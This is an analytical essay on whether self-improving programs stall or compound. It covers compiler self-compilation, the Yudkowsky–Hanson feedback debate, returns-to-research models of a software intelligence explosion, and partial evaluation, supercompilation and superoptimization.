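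Tim Tyler, who had worked on refactoring tools (programs that reorganize source code without changing its behaviour), had also written about the subject. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyler had read his analysis of the self-optimizing compiler, forgotten it, and reinvented it as a crushing objection of his own. Tyler replied that his essay dated from 3 February and Yudkowsky's from 25 November.

Going by those two dates, Tyler came first. But Yudkowsky had made the same point to Hanson ten years earlier, and had credited Clemmensen with the self-optimizing compiler before either essay appeared. None of this shows that Tyler copied anything, since anyone who knows how compilers work could think of the example independently.

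The two also drew different lessons from it. In Tyler's view, machines gradually learn how to modify code, and refactoring tools improve through thousands or even millions of tiny steps. He saw no sign of a sudden jump, but he didn't claim that progress would stop. Someone objected that humans were writing the code for those steps, and that self-improvement might look quite different if machines wrote it faster. I think this objection is fair, because the history of refactoring tools shows how fast people improve them, which is weak evidence about a program that could take over the work.

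### Twenty per cent, three per cent, nothing

Later surveys added numbers to the argument. In Yampolskiy's example, someone applies an optimizing program to its own source code. The first application improves its efficiency "perhaps by 20%", the second by 3%, and after a few more rounds the improvement reaches zero. The same passage appears in Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a shorter conference paper.

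The 20% and 3% figures are illustrations rather than measurements, so they aren't comparable with the timings from GCC, Clang and rustc. Yampolskiy names no compiler, test program or machine, and the word "perhaps" is his. He cites Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a critique of the philosopher David Chalmers's account of the singularity. That paper is about whether intelligence can arise in a system cut off from the world, which makes it an unlikely source for compiler benchmarks.

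The series also seems to contradict the proof that a compiler's third stage equals its second. If the second run adds nothing, it is unclear where the 3% comes from.

Yampolskiy probably has a different procedure in mind. In self-compilation, the team gives the compiler the same source code C every time. His example is supercompilation, which works through how a program will run and writes a more efficient version that can serve as the next input. If O is what the optimizer does to a program and P0 is the optimizer's original text, the first application gives P1 = O(P0). Since O preserves behaviour, P1 does exactly what P0 does, but faster, so running P1 on its own text gives P2 = O(P1) = O(O(P0)).

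A second pass over the changed code can find further improvements. The first pass might establish that a certain value is always 7, and the second could then delete code that runs only when that value is above 10. If Yampolskiy's figures are read as savings in time, a task that took 100 seconds would take 80 after the first pass and 77.6 after the second.

But the optimizer doesn't get better at optimizing. Running the slow original, P0, on P1 would produce the same P2, only later. The extra 3% comes from making a second pass, which can help any program, not just the optimizer. The procedure ends when a pass makes no changes.

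Yampolskiy presents the series as an instance of a general rule that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they can't leave. The rule doesn't predict how soon growth ends, so it isn't a powerful argument against an intelligence explosion. Bacteria in a dish stop multiplying when their food runs out, but they may have doubled dozens of times by then. The rule also doesn't explain why a compiler reaches its fixed point almost at once, which is due to what the compiler does to programs.

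### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An optimizing compiler can change how fast a program runs and how much memory it needs, but it can't change what the program outputs.
2. The output of a compiler is the code it emits.
3. So a compiler that optimizes itself produces a copy that emits the same code as before, for every input.
4. An optimizer becomes better at optimizing only if it emits better code for some input.
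5. So the copy is faster than the original, but no better at optimizing.
6. A faster copy finds nothing that the original missed, provided that the original had time to finish.
7. So once the compiler has optimized its own source code, doing it again adds nothing.

Any program that improves itself only through behaviour-preserving optimization can make a one-time gain, or a few gains if it goes over its own changed text several times, and then it stalls. I'll call this the narrow conclusion. The argument for it is sound as long as the program is deterministic and isn't cut off by a time limit.

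The broad conclusion is that all self-improvement stalls. Nothing in the seven steps leads there, since every one of them is about optimizers that preserve behaviour. To get to the broad conclusion, one has to add a premise along these lines:

8. Whatever a program changes about itself, its ability to find further improvements either stays the same or grows too slowly to make up for the easy improvements it has used up.

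The compiler illustrates the first half of this premise for one kind of change. It is a poor basis for generalizing to other kinds, because compiler writers deliberately rule those out. A compiler that changed the code it emits when it optimized itself would have a bug, and GCC compares stages 2 and 3 to catch such bugs.

The second half is Hanson's objection from 1998, which doesn't depend on the compiler. His imaginary AI does get faster at finding and carrying out improvements. If its progress slows, that is because the remaining ideas get harder faster than the AI gets better. This depends on how quickly ideas get harder in a particular field, and a compiler that never gets better at optimizing isn't evidence either way.

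People who reject premise 8 can also cite Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. Yampolskiy reports that it assumes a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next AI. Premise 8 is almost the opposite. The compiler example doesn't refute this thesis, because compiling itself doesn't make a compiler more intelligent, but it does refute the cruder idea that a program will keep improving simply because it can work on itself.

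### Who holds which conclusion

From 1998 onwards, Yudkowsky consistently accepted the narrow conclusion and rejected the broad one. He expected an intelligence explosion, and he used the compiler as an example of self-improvement that wouldn't cause one. People now use the example to argue against his view, which is a little unfair to him.

Yampolskiy doesn't draw the broad conclusion either. He classes the compiler as ordinary self-improvement, where diminishing returns set in quickly, and distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. He writes that the recursive kind in theory avoids diminishing returns, but this is partly true by definition and doesn't show that such a program is possible. In 2015 he knew of no working example, considered that improvements might have an upper limit, and called it an open problem whether any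 system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

Heylighen comes closer to the broad conclusion, but for a different reason. He rejects the idea that intelligence could arise in a closed system, such as a program improving itself in isolation, because he thinks it depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* he still expects superhuman intelligence to emerge, but only from a network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the Global Brain.

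One reader who replied to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay fully supported the broad conclusion. The reader argued that all insights eventually stop producing gains, as EURISKO's did, and that endless gains from applying some rule, or some rule about rules, were a fantasy. The reader also thought humans had no special access to insight. This is premise 8 in its strongest form. The reader's example, EURISKO, is more relevant than a compiler that can't change its own methods, because EURISKO could.

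## When do repeated gains fade, and when do they compound?

The proof that self-compilation yields only one gain doesn't cover a compiler that runs out of time before searching all its possible optimizations. Such a compiler does get better at optimizing by compiling itself, and the question is by how much.

### A compiler that runs out of time

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a compiler that makes itself 20% faster by optimizing its own source code would then reach gains of 24% and 24.8% over its original speed, but never more than 25%. Suppose the compiler spends an hour on its source code and finds optimizations that make the new copy 20% faster. The new copy also gets an hour with the same source code, and it searches 20% more. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, it is now 20% × 1.2, or 24%. The next copy runs at 1.24 times the original speed, so it finds a gain of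 20% × 1.24, or 24.8%.

Each of these figures compares a copy with the original compiler, so the second round adds 4 percentage points to the first round's gain, the third adds 0.8 and the fourth 0.16. The total levels off at the gain *s* that another round would leave unchanged, so *s* = 0.2 × (1 + *s*), which gives *s* = 0.25, or 25%.

The same arithmetic covers stronger and weaker feedback:

    s(n+1) = g + k · s(n)

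Here s(n) is the total gain after n rounds, g is the gain from the first round, and k is the feedback factor, which is each round's added gain divided by the previous round's. The rounds add g, then gk, then gk², and so on. When k is below 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − k). The table shows the total gain when the first round gains 20%.

| k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
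|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 200% | none |
| 1.1 | 20% | 42% | 66.2% | 122.1% | 318.7% | none |

An ordinary compiler has k = 0, and Yudkowsky's time-limited one has k = 0.2. At k = 1, every round adds another 20 points, which is a shrinking share of the speed already reached. At k = 1.1, each addition is a tenth larger than the last, and after 50 rounds the program runs at about 234 times its starting speed.

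If k is below 1, the gains fade and the program's speed approaches a limit, but that limit can be high. With k = 0.99, the same first gain of 20% gives a limit of 21 times the original speed, although it takes 69 rounds to get halfway there.

In Yudkowsky's example, k equals g because he assumed gains are proportional to search time. Under that assumption, the compiler would have to double its speed in the first round to reach k = 1. The largest gain in the Clang timings above was about 41% more speed, from combining a profile, LTO and BOLT. If a time-limited search had produced that gain, and gains stayed proportional, the total gain from repeated rounds would level off at just under 70%.

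### Does twice the searching find twice as much?

Yudkowsky himself called the proportional assumption unrealistic. A well-designed search tries the most promising optimizations first, so extra time goes into less promising ones. If the gain instead grew with the square root of the amount of searching, it would rise from 20% to 21.9% to 22.1% and then barely change.

Yudkowsky (2013) gives a harsher version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as part of a sceptical case that he calls the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 100, with natural logarithms, the successive results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651. The feedback factor is about 0.01, so nearly all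 of the gain comes in the first round.

Extra search can also produce more than proportional gains for a while. Suppose the original compiler would need 70 minutes to find an optimization that doubles its speed, but has only 60. A copy that is 20% faster finds it in just over 58 minutes. The next copy is then more than twice as fast as the original and can search far beyond the point where the original stopped, though there may be no more large gains to find. Because k can vary from one stretch of the search to the next, the constant values in the table are a simplification. If the list of optimizations is finite, it eventually runs out, and k is then 0 whatever it was before.

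### Shorter rounds

So far every round has taken an hour. A faster compiler could use its speed to stop early instead of searching more. If the copy that is 20% faster stops after 50 minutes, it has done as much searching as the original did in 60, so it finds the same 20% speedup and k is back to 0.

Rounds can get shorter while gains get larger only if the gains come from something other than extra search time, such as a better search method. Suppose they do, and each round is a fixed amount of work that a faster program finishes sooner. With k below 1, the program reaches the same limit earlier. With k = 1, it still gains 20 points per round, but the rounds keep getting shorter, so its speed grows exponentially, by about a fifth every hour. With k = 1.1, infinitely many rounds would mathematically fit into just under eight hours.

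*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a case like this that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If AI did the research that doubles the speed of computers, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year, and the next six months. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

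Nobody expects growth to literally reach infinity by a fixed date, and Ord shows how much that result depends on the length of the rounds shrinking towards zero. If rounds have any minimum length, only finitely many fit into a given time, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can be extremely fast but can't reach infinity by a fixed date. If the rounds shrink fast enough, growth would reach infinity even if every round added the same amount. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, in which case a program that improves by a fixed percentage each round would speed up for a while and then settle into fast exponential growth.

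The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. How fast a reaction grows also depends on how soon those neutrons come out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

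### Power, optimization and intelligence

The time-limited compiler has only speed to feed back into its work. Yudkowsky had a richer kind of feedback in mind in 1998, and Hanson pressed him to say exactly what it was. On 24 September Hanson offered a translation into symbols. P is the AI's computing power, O is how well optimized its code is, and I is its intelligence. The AI can work on any of them:

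    all its time on P:   P' = A(P, O, I)
    all its time on O:   O' = B(P, O, I)
    all its time on I:   I' = C(P, O, I)

A prime (') means the rate of change over time, and A, B and C are unknown functions. An AI that splits its time among the tasks gets the corresponding share of each rate. Because every rate depends on all three quantities, better-optimized code can speed up work on intelligence, and greater intelligence can speed up work on the code.

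Yudkowsky (1998) agreed in *Fwd: AI big wins*, but noted that an AI able to design chips might still not design better ones than people already had. He therefore usually held P constant and looked at optimization (O) and intelligence (I). The AI's first step in intelligence is C(P, O, I). Its second is C again, with the first step added to I, and its total improvement is the sum of all such steps. The ratio of one step to the one before is k. He imagined the AI raising its intelligence until it got stuck, then its optimization until it got stuck again, and alternating until neither helped.

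An ordinary compiler fits into this scheme as a program whose I never changes. One self-compilation raises O, and after that B is zero.

Yudkowsky presumed that the sum would be finite for an AI with fixed hardware. He called the result a bottleneck if the sum was small and a breakthrough if it was large. He cared about whether the AI would get far enough to design radically better hardware before it stalled. So his case for an explosion never required k to stay above 1 on fixed hardware, and a long run at 0.99 might be enough.

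### Flat or sharp

Hanson wanted an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, since so far it was only one possibility among many. Yudkowsky answered that for any reasonable function f, the equation y' = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that improvements either fade or sustain themselves.

As mathematics this is false. Take y' = √y, starting from y = 1. The solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which grows without limit, so it isn't flat. It isn't sharp either:

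| t | y | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% per unit of time |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 36 | 17% |
| 100 | 2,601 | 2% |

Each unit of time adds more than the last, but a shrinking fraction of the existing total. Ordinary exponential growth, y' = y, is another counterexample. Yudkowsky himself used it in the same message to describe technological progress by people of constant intelligence.

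For technology that raises intelligence, he proposed a different equation, in which the level of technology, y, grows at a rate of e^y. This reaches infinity in finite time, but the equation doesn't quite follow from his reasoning. If intelligence equals y and sets technology's percentage growth rate, then y' = y × y, or y². That also reaches infinity in finite time, so the slip doesn't affect his conclusion, which depends on the assumption that intelligence keeps pace with technology.

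Hanson objected within a day. As Yudkowsky quotes him, Hanson argued that C could curve either way. If each extra bit of intelligence adds less to the AI's rate of improvement than the last, growth is slower than exponential. If it adds more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still look slow for a long time. Many functions don't follow either pattern consistently. Hanson asked why the explosive kind was more realistic.

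Yudkowsky had two reasons to doubt that a self-improving machine would improve steadily. First, he wrote that the same optimization trick doesn't work twice, and compared reusing one to the joke about compressing all of Usenet to one byte by running a compression program repeatedly. A small gain would therefore lead to no further gains, while a large one would free enough computing power for a major redesign, which would probably bring another large gain. Second, he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a machine so different in speed from a brain improved at a pace that looked steady to people.

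The point about coincidence is better than the claim about equations. If the unit of time in the square-root example were a millisecond, y would pass three trillion within an hour, and anyone watching would call that sharp. But the point about coincidence concerns the time scale, not whether the proportional growth rate rises or falls. The point about small and large gains assumes an answer to Hanson's question, since it doesn't explain why one redesign should make the next one easy enough.

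### The easiest ideas first

Hanson objects that a sensible AI tries its easiest ideas first, which would make each success harder than the last. If every success still makes the AI 10% faster but takes 5% more work than the one before, the time per success falls by about 4.5% each round, because 1.05/1.10 is about 0.955. If each success takes 15% more work, the time rises by about 4.5%. After fifty successes the AI is 117 times as fast in either case, but the next success takes about a tenth as long as the first with the 5% increase, and more than nine times as long with the 15% increase.

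Hanson thought the objection applied equally to the architectural changes Yudkowsky was counting on. Ideas for those changes would also form a list, and whoever was choosing would start with the best. Yudkowsky granted that each list probably behaves as Hanson described, but said that a more intelligent AI can draw up a new list. If it can't, he argued, its intelligence hasn't risen enough and it can't keep improving.

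On 28 September Hanson accepted the new lists and pointed out that other forms of learning have them too. People also think of new ideas and re-rank old ones as they learn, and this has rarely produced growth faster than exponential. Yudkowsky had offered an explanation a day earlier. He thought human progress is steady because a society mixes many ordinary minds with a few creative ones. In his view, a genius eventually turns up to get past any obstacle, but no genius has an endless supply of insights, so a society made up entirely of Newtons would have a burst of ideas and then remain at Newton's level.

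If anything, this explanation suggests that a single AI is more likely to stall, as he acknowledged for any one level. A new list helps only if its ideas bring large enough gains, and are easy enough for the improved AI, that it can then draw up the next list. Neither man had a way to measure this, so the exchange left Hanson's question unanswered.

In 1999, a contributor to the same mailing list suggested dividing a program's increase in intelligence by its increase in complexity to get a gain factor. The contributor was discussing a self-improving program that had stopped after two or three rounds. A program usually gets more complicated as it gets smarter, which makes it harder for the program to understand and improve itself again. A program that becomes 50% smarter and 25% more complicated has a gain factor of 2, and each step leads to a larger one. If becoming 10% smarter makes it 20%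 more complicated, the factor is 0.5 and the program won't get far. The factor may also change along the way, so a program that starts well can get stuck if its factor drops below 1.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because a more complicated program isn't always harder to improve by the same percentage. Sometimes an improvement makes the program simpler, as when Wirth replaced his compiler's sorted tree with a list. But the ratio is still the right comparison, because it compares ability with difficulty, while k measures only the size of successive gains.

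### Returns to research

Growth economists make this comparison with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to AI software. With S for the level of software and R for the research going into it, and leaving out a constant, it is

    growth rate of S = R^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, like a percentage per year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research raises that rate. Doubling research doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) quantifies Hanson's objection by measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces.

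If R stays fixed, growth slows down as S rises. In self-improvement R rises too, because better software does more research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that has taken over all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. If progress halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same machines can run twice as many, so R is proportional to S. If progress makes each AI more capable instead, they assume the same proportion but call the assumption potentially questionable. Putting S in place of R gives

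    growth rate of S = S^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates as S rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ = β.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and illustrates it with AIs that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit into eight months. Progress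 accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. In the slowing case r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case about 1.71.

An r below 1 is different from a k below 1 in the compiler table, because k, the feedback factor, compares absolute gains, while r concerns the percentage growth rate. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, r is 0.5 but k is above 1. The equation then becomes the square-root example, in which software improves forever and gains more each year than the year before. An ordinary compiler doesn't correspond to any positive r, because its gains stop, and growth under this equation never stops completely.

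Two fields with the same r can also progress at different speeds. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long. Starting from a doubling time of one year, infinitely many doublings would take 3.4 years in the first case and 6.3 years in the second.

The condition r > 1 also depends on R rising as fast as S. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research that needs computers for experiments as well as AI labour. In one version of their model, a share γ (gamma) of the research input comes from these computers, and software progress doesn't increase that part of the input. Acceleration then requires (1 − γ)λ to exceed β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, for example, r is 1.43, but a computer share of 40% lowers the effective ratio to 0.86. If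 labour is an even poorer substitute for computers, acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and that would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

Tasks that AI can't do cause a similar problem. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks, and no task can make up for another, research can go at most ten times as fast as people could manage alone, however many AIs do the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore splits r into two ratios, both of which have to exceed 1. One measures how fast progress increases the supply of AI labour, and the other measures how fast it raises the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks. Treating research as a single quantity also has the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could outdo any leading AI researcher,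 which the split avoids.

Estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push r down, so even a reliable figure above 1 would apply only to the range in which it was measured. Tadepalli distinguishes a temporary rise in the growth rate from self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.

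### Level effects and growth effects

Economists distinguish improvements that raise the level of something from improvements that raise its growth rate. Suppose the number of human researchers grows by 5% a year, with λ and β both equal to 1, so that software also grows by 5% a year. A new tool then gives every researcher a one-time 20% increase in productivity. Software growth jumps to 6%, but the extra progress uses up easy ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to 5%. Software ends up permanently 20% better than it would have been without the tool, which is a level effect. A growth effect would have kept the growth rate permanently above 5%.

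When the software does its own research, the same tool has a different effect depending on r:

| λ | β | r | Lasting effect of a single 20% rise in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | software ends up about 20% better than without the tool; the growth rate returns to its old path |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the growth rate is 9.5% higher for good, for example 10.95% a year where it was 10% |
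| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | every later doubling takes a sixth less time |

The tool does not change r in any row. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same result in a related model, where higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the process amplifies itself. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of compounding, and a process that has begun to compound may still look slow.

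Self-compilation has a level effect on compile speed. In the invented example, it cut the wait from 100 seconds to 60, and repeating it brought no further gain. It can still help in a larger loop, because programmers who wait less may write the next version sooner. Like the tool in the table, it raises their productivity once, and whether the effect fades or compounds depends on the returns to their research.

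## What can automatic optimization change in a program, and what can it not?

A compiler that compiles itself gets no better at optimizing, because the faster copy emits exactly the same code as before. But almost all users need only a correct program, and most source code has many correct translations, some much faster than others. For example, a compiler may compile a line that converts days to seconds to either three multiplications or one, and both versions are correct.

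### Two readings of "the same behaviour"

When the program being optimized is a compiler, "behaviour-preserving" can mean two things. On the exact-output reading, the optimized compiler must emit the same machine code as the original for every source program, so it cannot produce better code. On the correctness-only reading, it may emit any machine code that does what the source program prescribes. Under this reading, a compiler that replaced its own clumsy treatment of multiplication with constant folding would still preserve its behaviour.

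Compilers already make changes of this kind to other programs. Under the "as-if rule" in C and C++, a compiler may change anything as long as the program's observable behaviour is as if the machine had followed the source step by step. The languages also leave some cases undefined, and in those cases even the output can differ. A reader commenting on the paper *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* gave the example of shortening `x*15/3` to `x*5`. If x is 200 million and the largest integer the type can hold is about 2.1 billion, `x*15` overflows but `x*5` does not. C doesn't define the result of signed integer overflow, so two correct compilers can produce programs that print different numbers.

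When a compiler compiles itself, its optimizer must preserve the observable behaviour of the compiler's source code, including the bytes the compiler writes to its output file. The optimizer has only that source code to work from, and the source doesn't specify that those bytes are machine code or that other bytes would work as well. To change the output, the optimizer would need a specification of what the compiler must do and a way to prove that the changed compiler still meets it.

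It would also need a different goal. The quickest correct compiler is probably one that skips nearly all optimization, so an optimizer that targeted only compile speed would make the compiler produce worse code. Someone has to specify that the emitted programs should be fast, on what kind of work, and how much extra compile time is acceptable. Improving the compiler then still requires inventing optimizations. The correctness-only reading allows a compiler to do this for itself but doesn't provide a method for finding them.

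Giving up exact output could also break reproducible builds, a concern that another reader of the same announcement raised. Such builds let anyone compile published source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed file. A compiler that searches for good code until a deadline may find better code on a faster machine and emit a different file. GCC's comparison of its second and third builds could fail for the same reason.

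### Specializing a program to part of its input

Partial evaluation is a stronger method than constant folding, and researchers have applied it to itself. A partial evaluator, or specializer, takes a program together with part of its input and emits a new program that needs only the rest. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, illustrate it with a program that raises x to the power n:

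    f(n, x) = 1                 if n = 0
              f(n/2, x)²        if n is even
              x · f(n − 1, x)   if n is odd

If n is always 5, the specializer can settle every test in advance and follow the calls through from 5 to 4, 2, 1 and 0. What remains is

    f5(x) = x · (x²)²

This takes three multiplications instead of four, with no tests or calls. Fixing x but not n would gain almost nothing, because n determines which steps the program takes.

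The method also works on interpreters. An interpreter runs a program without translating it. It reads each instruction and works out what to do, repeating that work every time it returns to the same instruction. Its two inputs are the program's text and the program's data. If a specializer fixes the text, it can do that work just once. The result needs only the data, so it is a compiled version of the program.

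This is the first of the three Futamura projections, named after the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura. The specializer, which Jones and colleagues call mix, also takes two inputs, a program and the part of that program's input to fix. Specializing mix to an interpreter produces a compiler, since the result takes a program text and emits the compiled version. Specializing mix to itself produces a compiler generator, which takes an interpreter and emits a compiler.

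Jones and colleagues timed all three projections on a Sun workstation of the period, using a 31-line interpreter. The last column gives the time for the same job when a tool produced by a later projection does it instead of mix.

| What mix specializes | Fixed input | Result | Time with mix | Time with the specialized tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the interpreter | a 4-line program | compiled program | 2.63 seconds | 0.27 seconds (compiler) |
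| mix | the interpreter | compiler | 28.90 seconds | 3.37 seconds (compiler generator) |
| mix | mix | compiler generator | 59.30 seconds | 7.13 seconds (compiler generator) |

The compiled program itself ran in 0.010 seconds, against 0.085 under the interpreter. The speedup is between eight and ten times at every level, but these speedups don't multiply because they apply to different jobs. The compiled program takes 0.010 seconds whether mix or the compiler produced it, because both emit the same program. The later projections shorten only the wait for it. Generating the compiler with mix takes 28.90 seconds and saves 2.36 seconds per program, so on programs like this one it saves time overall only from the thirteenth onward.

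The generator can also process mix, as the bottom right entry in the table shows. Write cogen for the generator. By construction, cogen(p) is whatever mix(mix, p) would be, so

    cogen = mix(mix, mix)
    cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen

The generator reproduces itself. As with self-compilation, the job gets faster once, from 59.30 seconds to 7.13, and its product stays the same.

In 2009 Robert Glück proposed continuing the series to a fourth projection and beyond. With the same specializer, a fourth step can only return the same generator, but it becomes useful once someone has written a better specializer. If the old generator processes the new specializer, and each resulting generator then processes it too, the third run produces the generator that the new specializer would have made from itself, and a fourth run changes nothing. The improvement comes from whoever wrote the new specializer,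 and the repeated runs only transfer it to the generator.

Getting self-application to work took a good deal of human help. Futamura's idea dates from 1971, but for years experiments used enormous amounts of memory and disk space with little result. In 1984, researchers got it to work by having an earlier phase mark which parts of a program depend only on the fixed input, so that mix no longer had to decide this as it ran. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this marking happens before the generated compiler has a program to translate, so it can't show which expressions in that program are constant. They knew of no compiler generated this way that did any constant folding.

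### Why specialization hits a limit

Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard proved that a basic specializer can speed a program up by at most a constant factor. For each choice of fixed input, there is a number K such that the specialized program is at most K times as fast as the original, however long the rest of the input is.

Jones and colleagues prove this by sorting the steps in an ordinary run of the original program into two kinds. Static steps depend only on the fixed input, so the specializer can carry them out in advance, while dynamic steps have to wait for the rest of the input. If specialization finishes after K steps, no run can contain K static steps in a row, because the specializer would have had to go through all of them and would have taken longer than it did. So there are at most K − 1 static steps for each dynamic one, and removing every static step makes the program at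 most K times as fast.

The result holds only if specialization finishes and every step takes the same time. The specializer may do arithmetic on known values, follow jumps and calls in advance, and make separate copies of a piece of code for different known values, but nothing more sophisticated. The bound is also far above the speedups people see in practice. In the book's tests, specializing one interpreter to three different programs made them 6.8, 9.2 and 20.3 times as fast. The largest speedup came from a program with an unusual amount of pointless work to remove, because it had a loop containing ten jumps in a row.

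*Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups* (2002) proves a similar limit for functional programming, where programs consist mainly of functions applied to arguments. If a language computes an argument before passing it to a function, the basic rules for rewriting programs can't make a program faster or slower by more than a constant factor. The limit disappears if the language recomputes the argument each time the function uses it, because a single rewriting step can then change how a program's running time grows with its input.

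Slightly cleverer optimizers escape the limit too. Jones and colleagues point out that merging repeated expressions can be enough, especially in a program that calls itself. Consider this one:

    f(n) = 1                       if n = 0
           f(n − 1) + f(n − 1)     otherwise

Computing f(30) as written takes 2,147,483,647 calls, because each call with n above 0 makes two more. If an optimizer detects that the two halves of the sum are identical, it can rewrite the program to compute f(n − 1) once and add the result to itself. Then f(30) takes 31 calls and gives the same answer.

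So the premise that an optimizer only makes the same program faster allows for speedups of tens of millions of times. But a compiler that removed a blunder like this one from its own code would still speed up compilation only once.

### From a naive algorithm to a better one

Valentin Turchin's supercompilation can optimize a program further than basic partial evaluation can because it uses information gained as the program runs. Turchin, quoted in *Solving SAT via Positive Supercompilation*, rejected the usual picture of optimization as a series of rules applied to the program text. In his approach "a program is seen as a machine", and the supercompiler follows its execution. Turchin (1986) describes the goal as a new program that is a self-sufficient model of the old one.

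The supercompiler runs the program with symbols in place of the unknown inputs. When a test could go either way, it follows both branches and records the test's result in each. When it reaches a situation it has already processed, it links back to the code it produced for it. This lets it remove data that one part of a program builds only for another part to take apart. According to *The Concept of Supercompilation*, it can also turn algorithms that go over their data several times into ones that go over it once.

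The standard example is searching a text for a pattern, say AAB. A naive program compares the pattern with the first three letters of the text, and if they don't match, it moves one place along and starts again. If the text begins AAA, the program matches the first two letters and fails on the third. It then moves one place along and checks whether the second letter is an A, which it has already checked.

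A supercompiler given the naive program and the fixed pattern AAB also has this information. On the branch where two As matched and the third letter wasn't a B, it has recorded that the second letter is an A. It can remove the repeated check of that letter, so the program goes straight to checking whether the third letter is an A. The resulting program never goes back in the text and works like the method that Knuth, Morris and Pratt designed by hand.

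For a pattern of 99 As followed by a B and a text of a million As, the naive program makes about 100 million comparisons and the improved one makes about 2 million.

This is in a sense the discovery of a better algorithm, but the example is less impressive than its reputation. Jones and colleagues note that specializing a matcher of this kind speeds it up by a factor of about the length of the pattern. That factor is constant for a fixed pattern, so the speedup doesn't break the limit. A partial evaluator also generally takes longer to produce the matcher than the Knuth-Morris-Pratt method does, so the hand-designed method is better if the pattern keeps changing.

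An ordinary partial evaluator can also turn a naive string matcher into the Knuth-Morris-Pratt matcher, if a person prepares the program first. In *On Obtaining Knuth, Morris, and Pratt's String Matcher by Partial Evaluation*, Ager, Danvy and Rohde (2002) rearrange a naive matcher so that backing up after a mismatch depends only on the pattern, which lets the partial evaluator do all of that work in advance. They proved that the result behaves exactly like the Knuth-Morris-Pratt matcher. Supercompilation saves human work because it doesn't need the rearrangement. But researchers chose this problem as a test because they already knew the answer, so passing it is poor evidence that a supercompiler can find algorithms nobody has thought of.

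Many of the best speedups are beyond these methods. A compiler would have a hard time recognizing every way of writing a slow sorting routine, and even if it did, it might not be allowed to substitute a fast one. The programmer may have picked the slow routine because it needs hardly any extra memory. The source code doesn't record that reason, just as a compiler's source code doesn't record that different output bytes would also be acceptable.

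### Searching for the best instructions

A superoptimizer tries sequences of machine instructions, usually starting with the shortest, until it finds one that does the same thing as the code it was given. It doesn't depend on a list of known improvements. To save time, it can first run each sequence on a few test inputs, then try to prove equivalence only for the sequences that pass.

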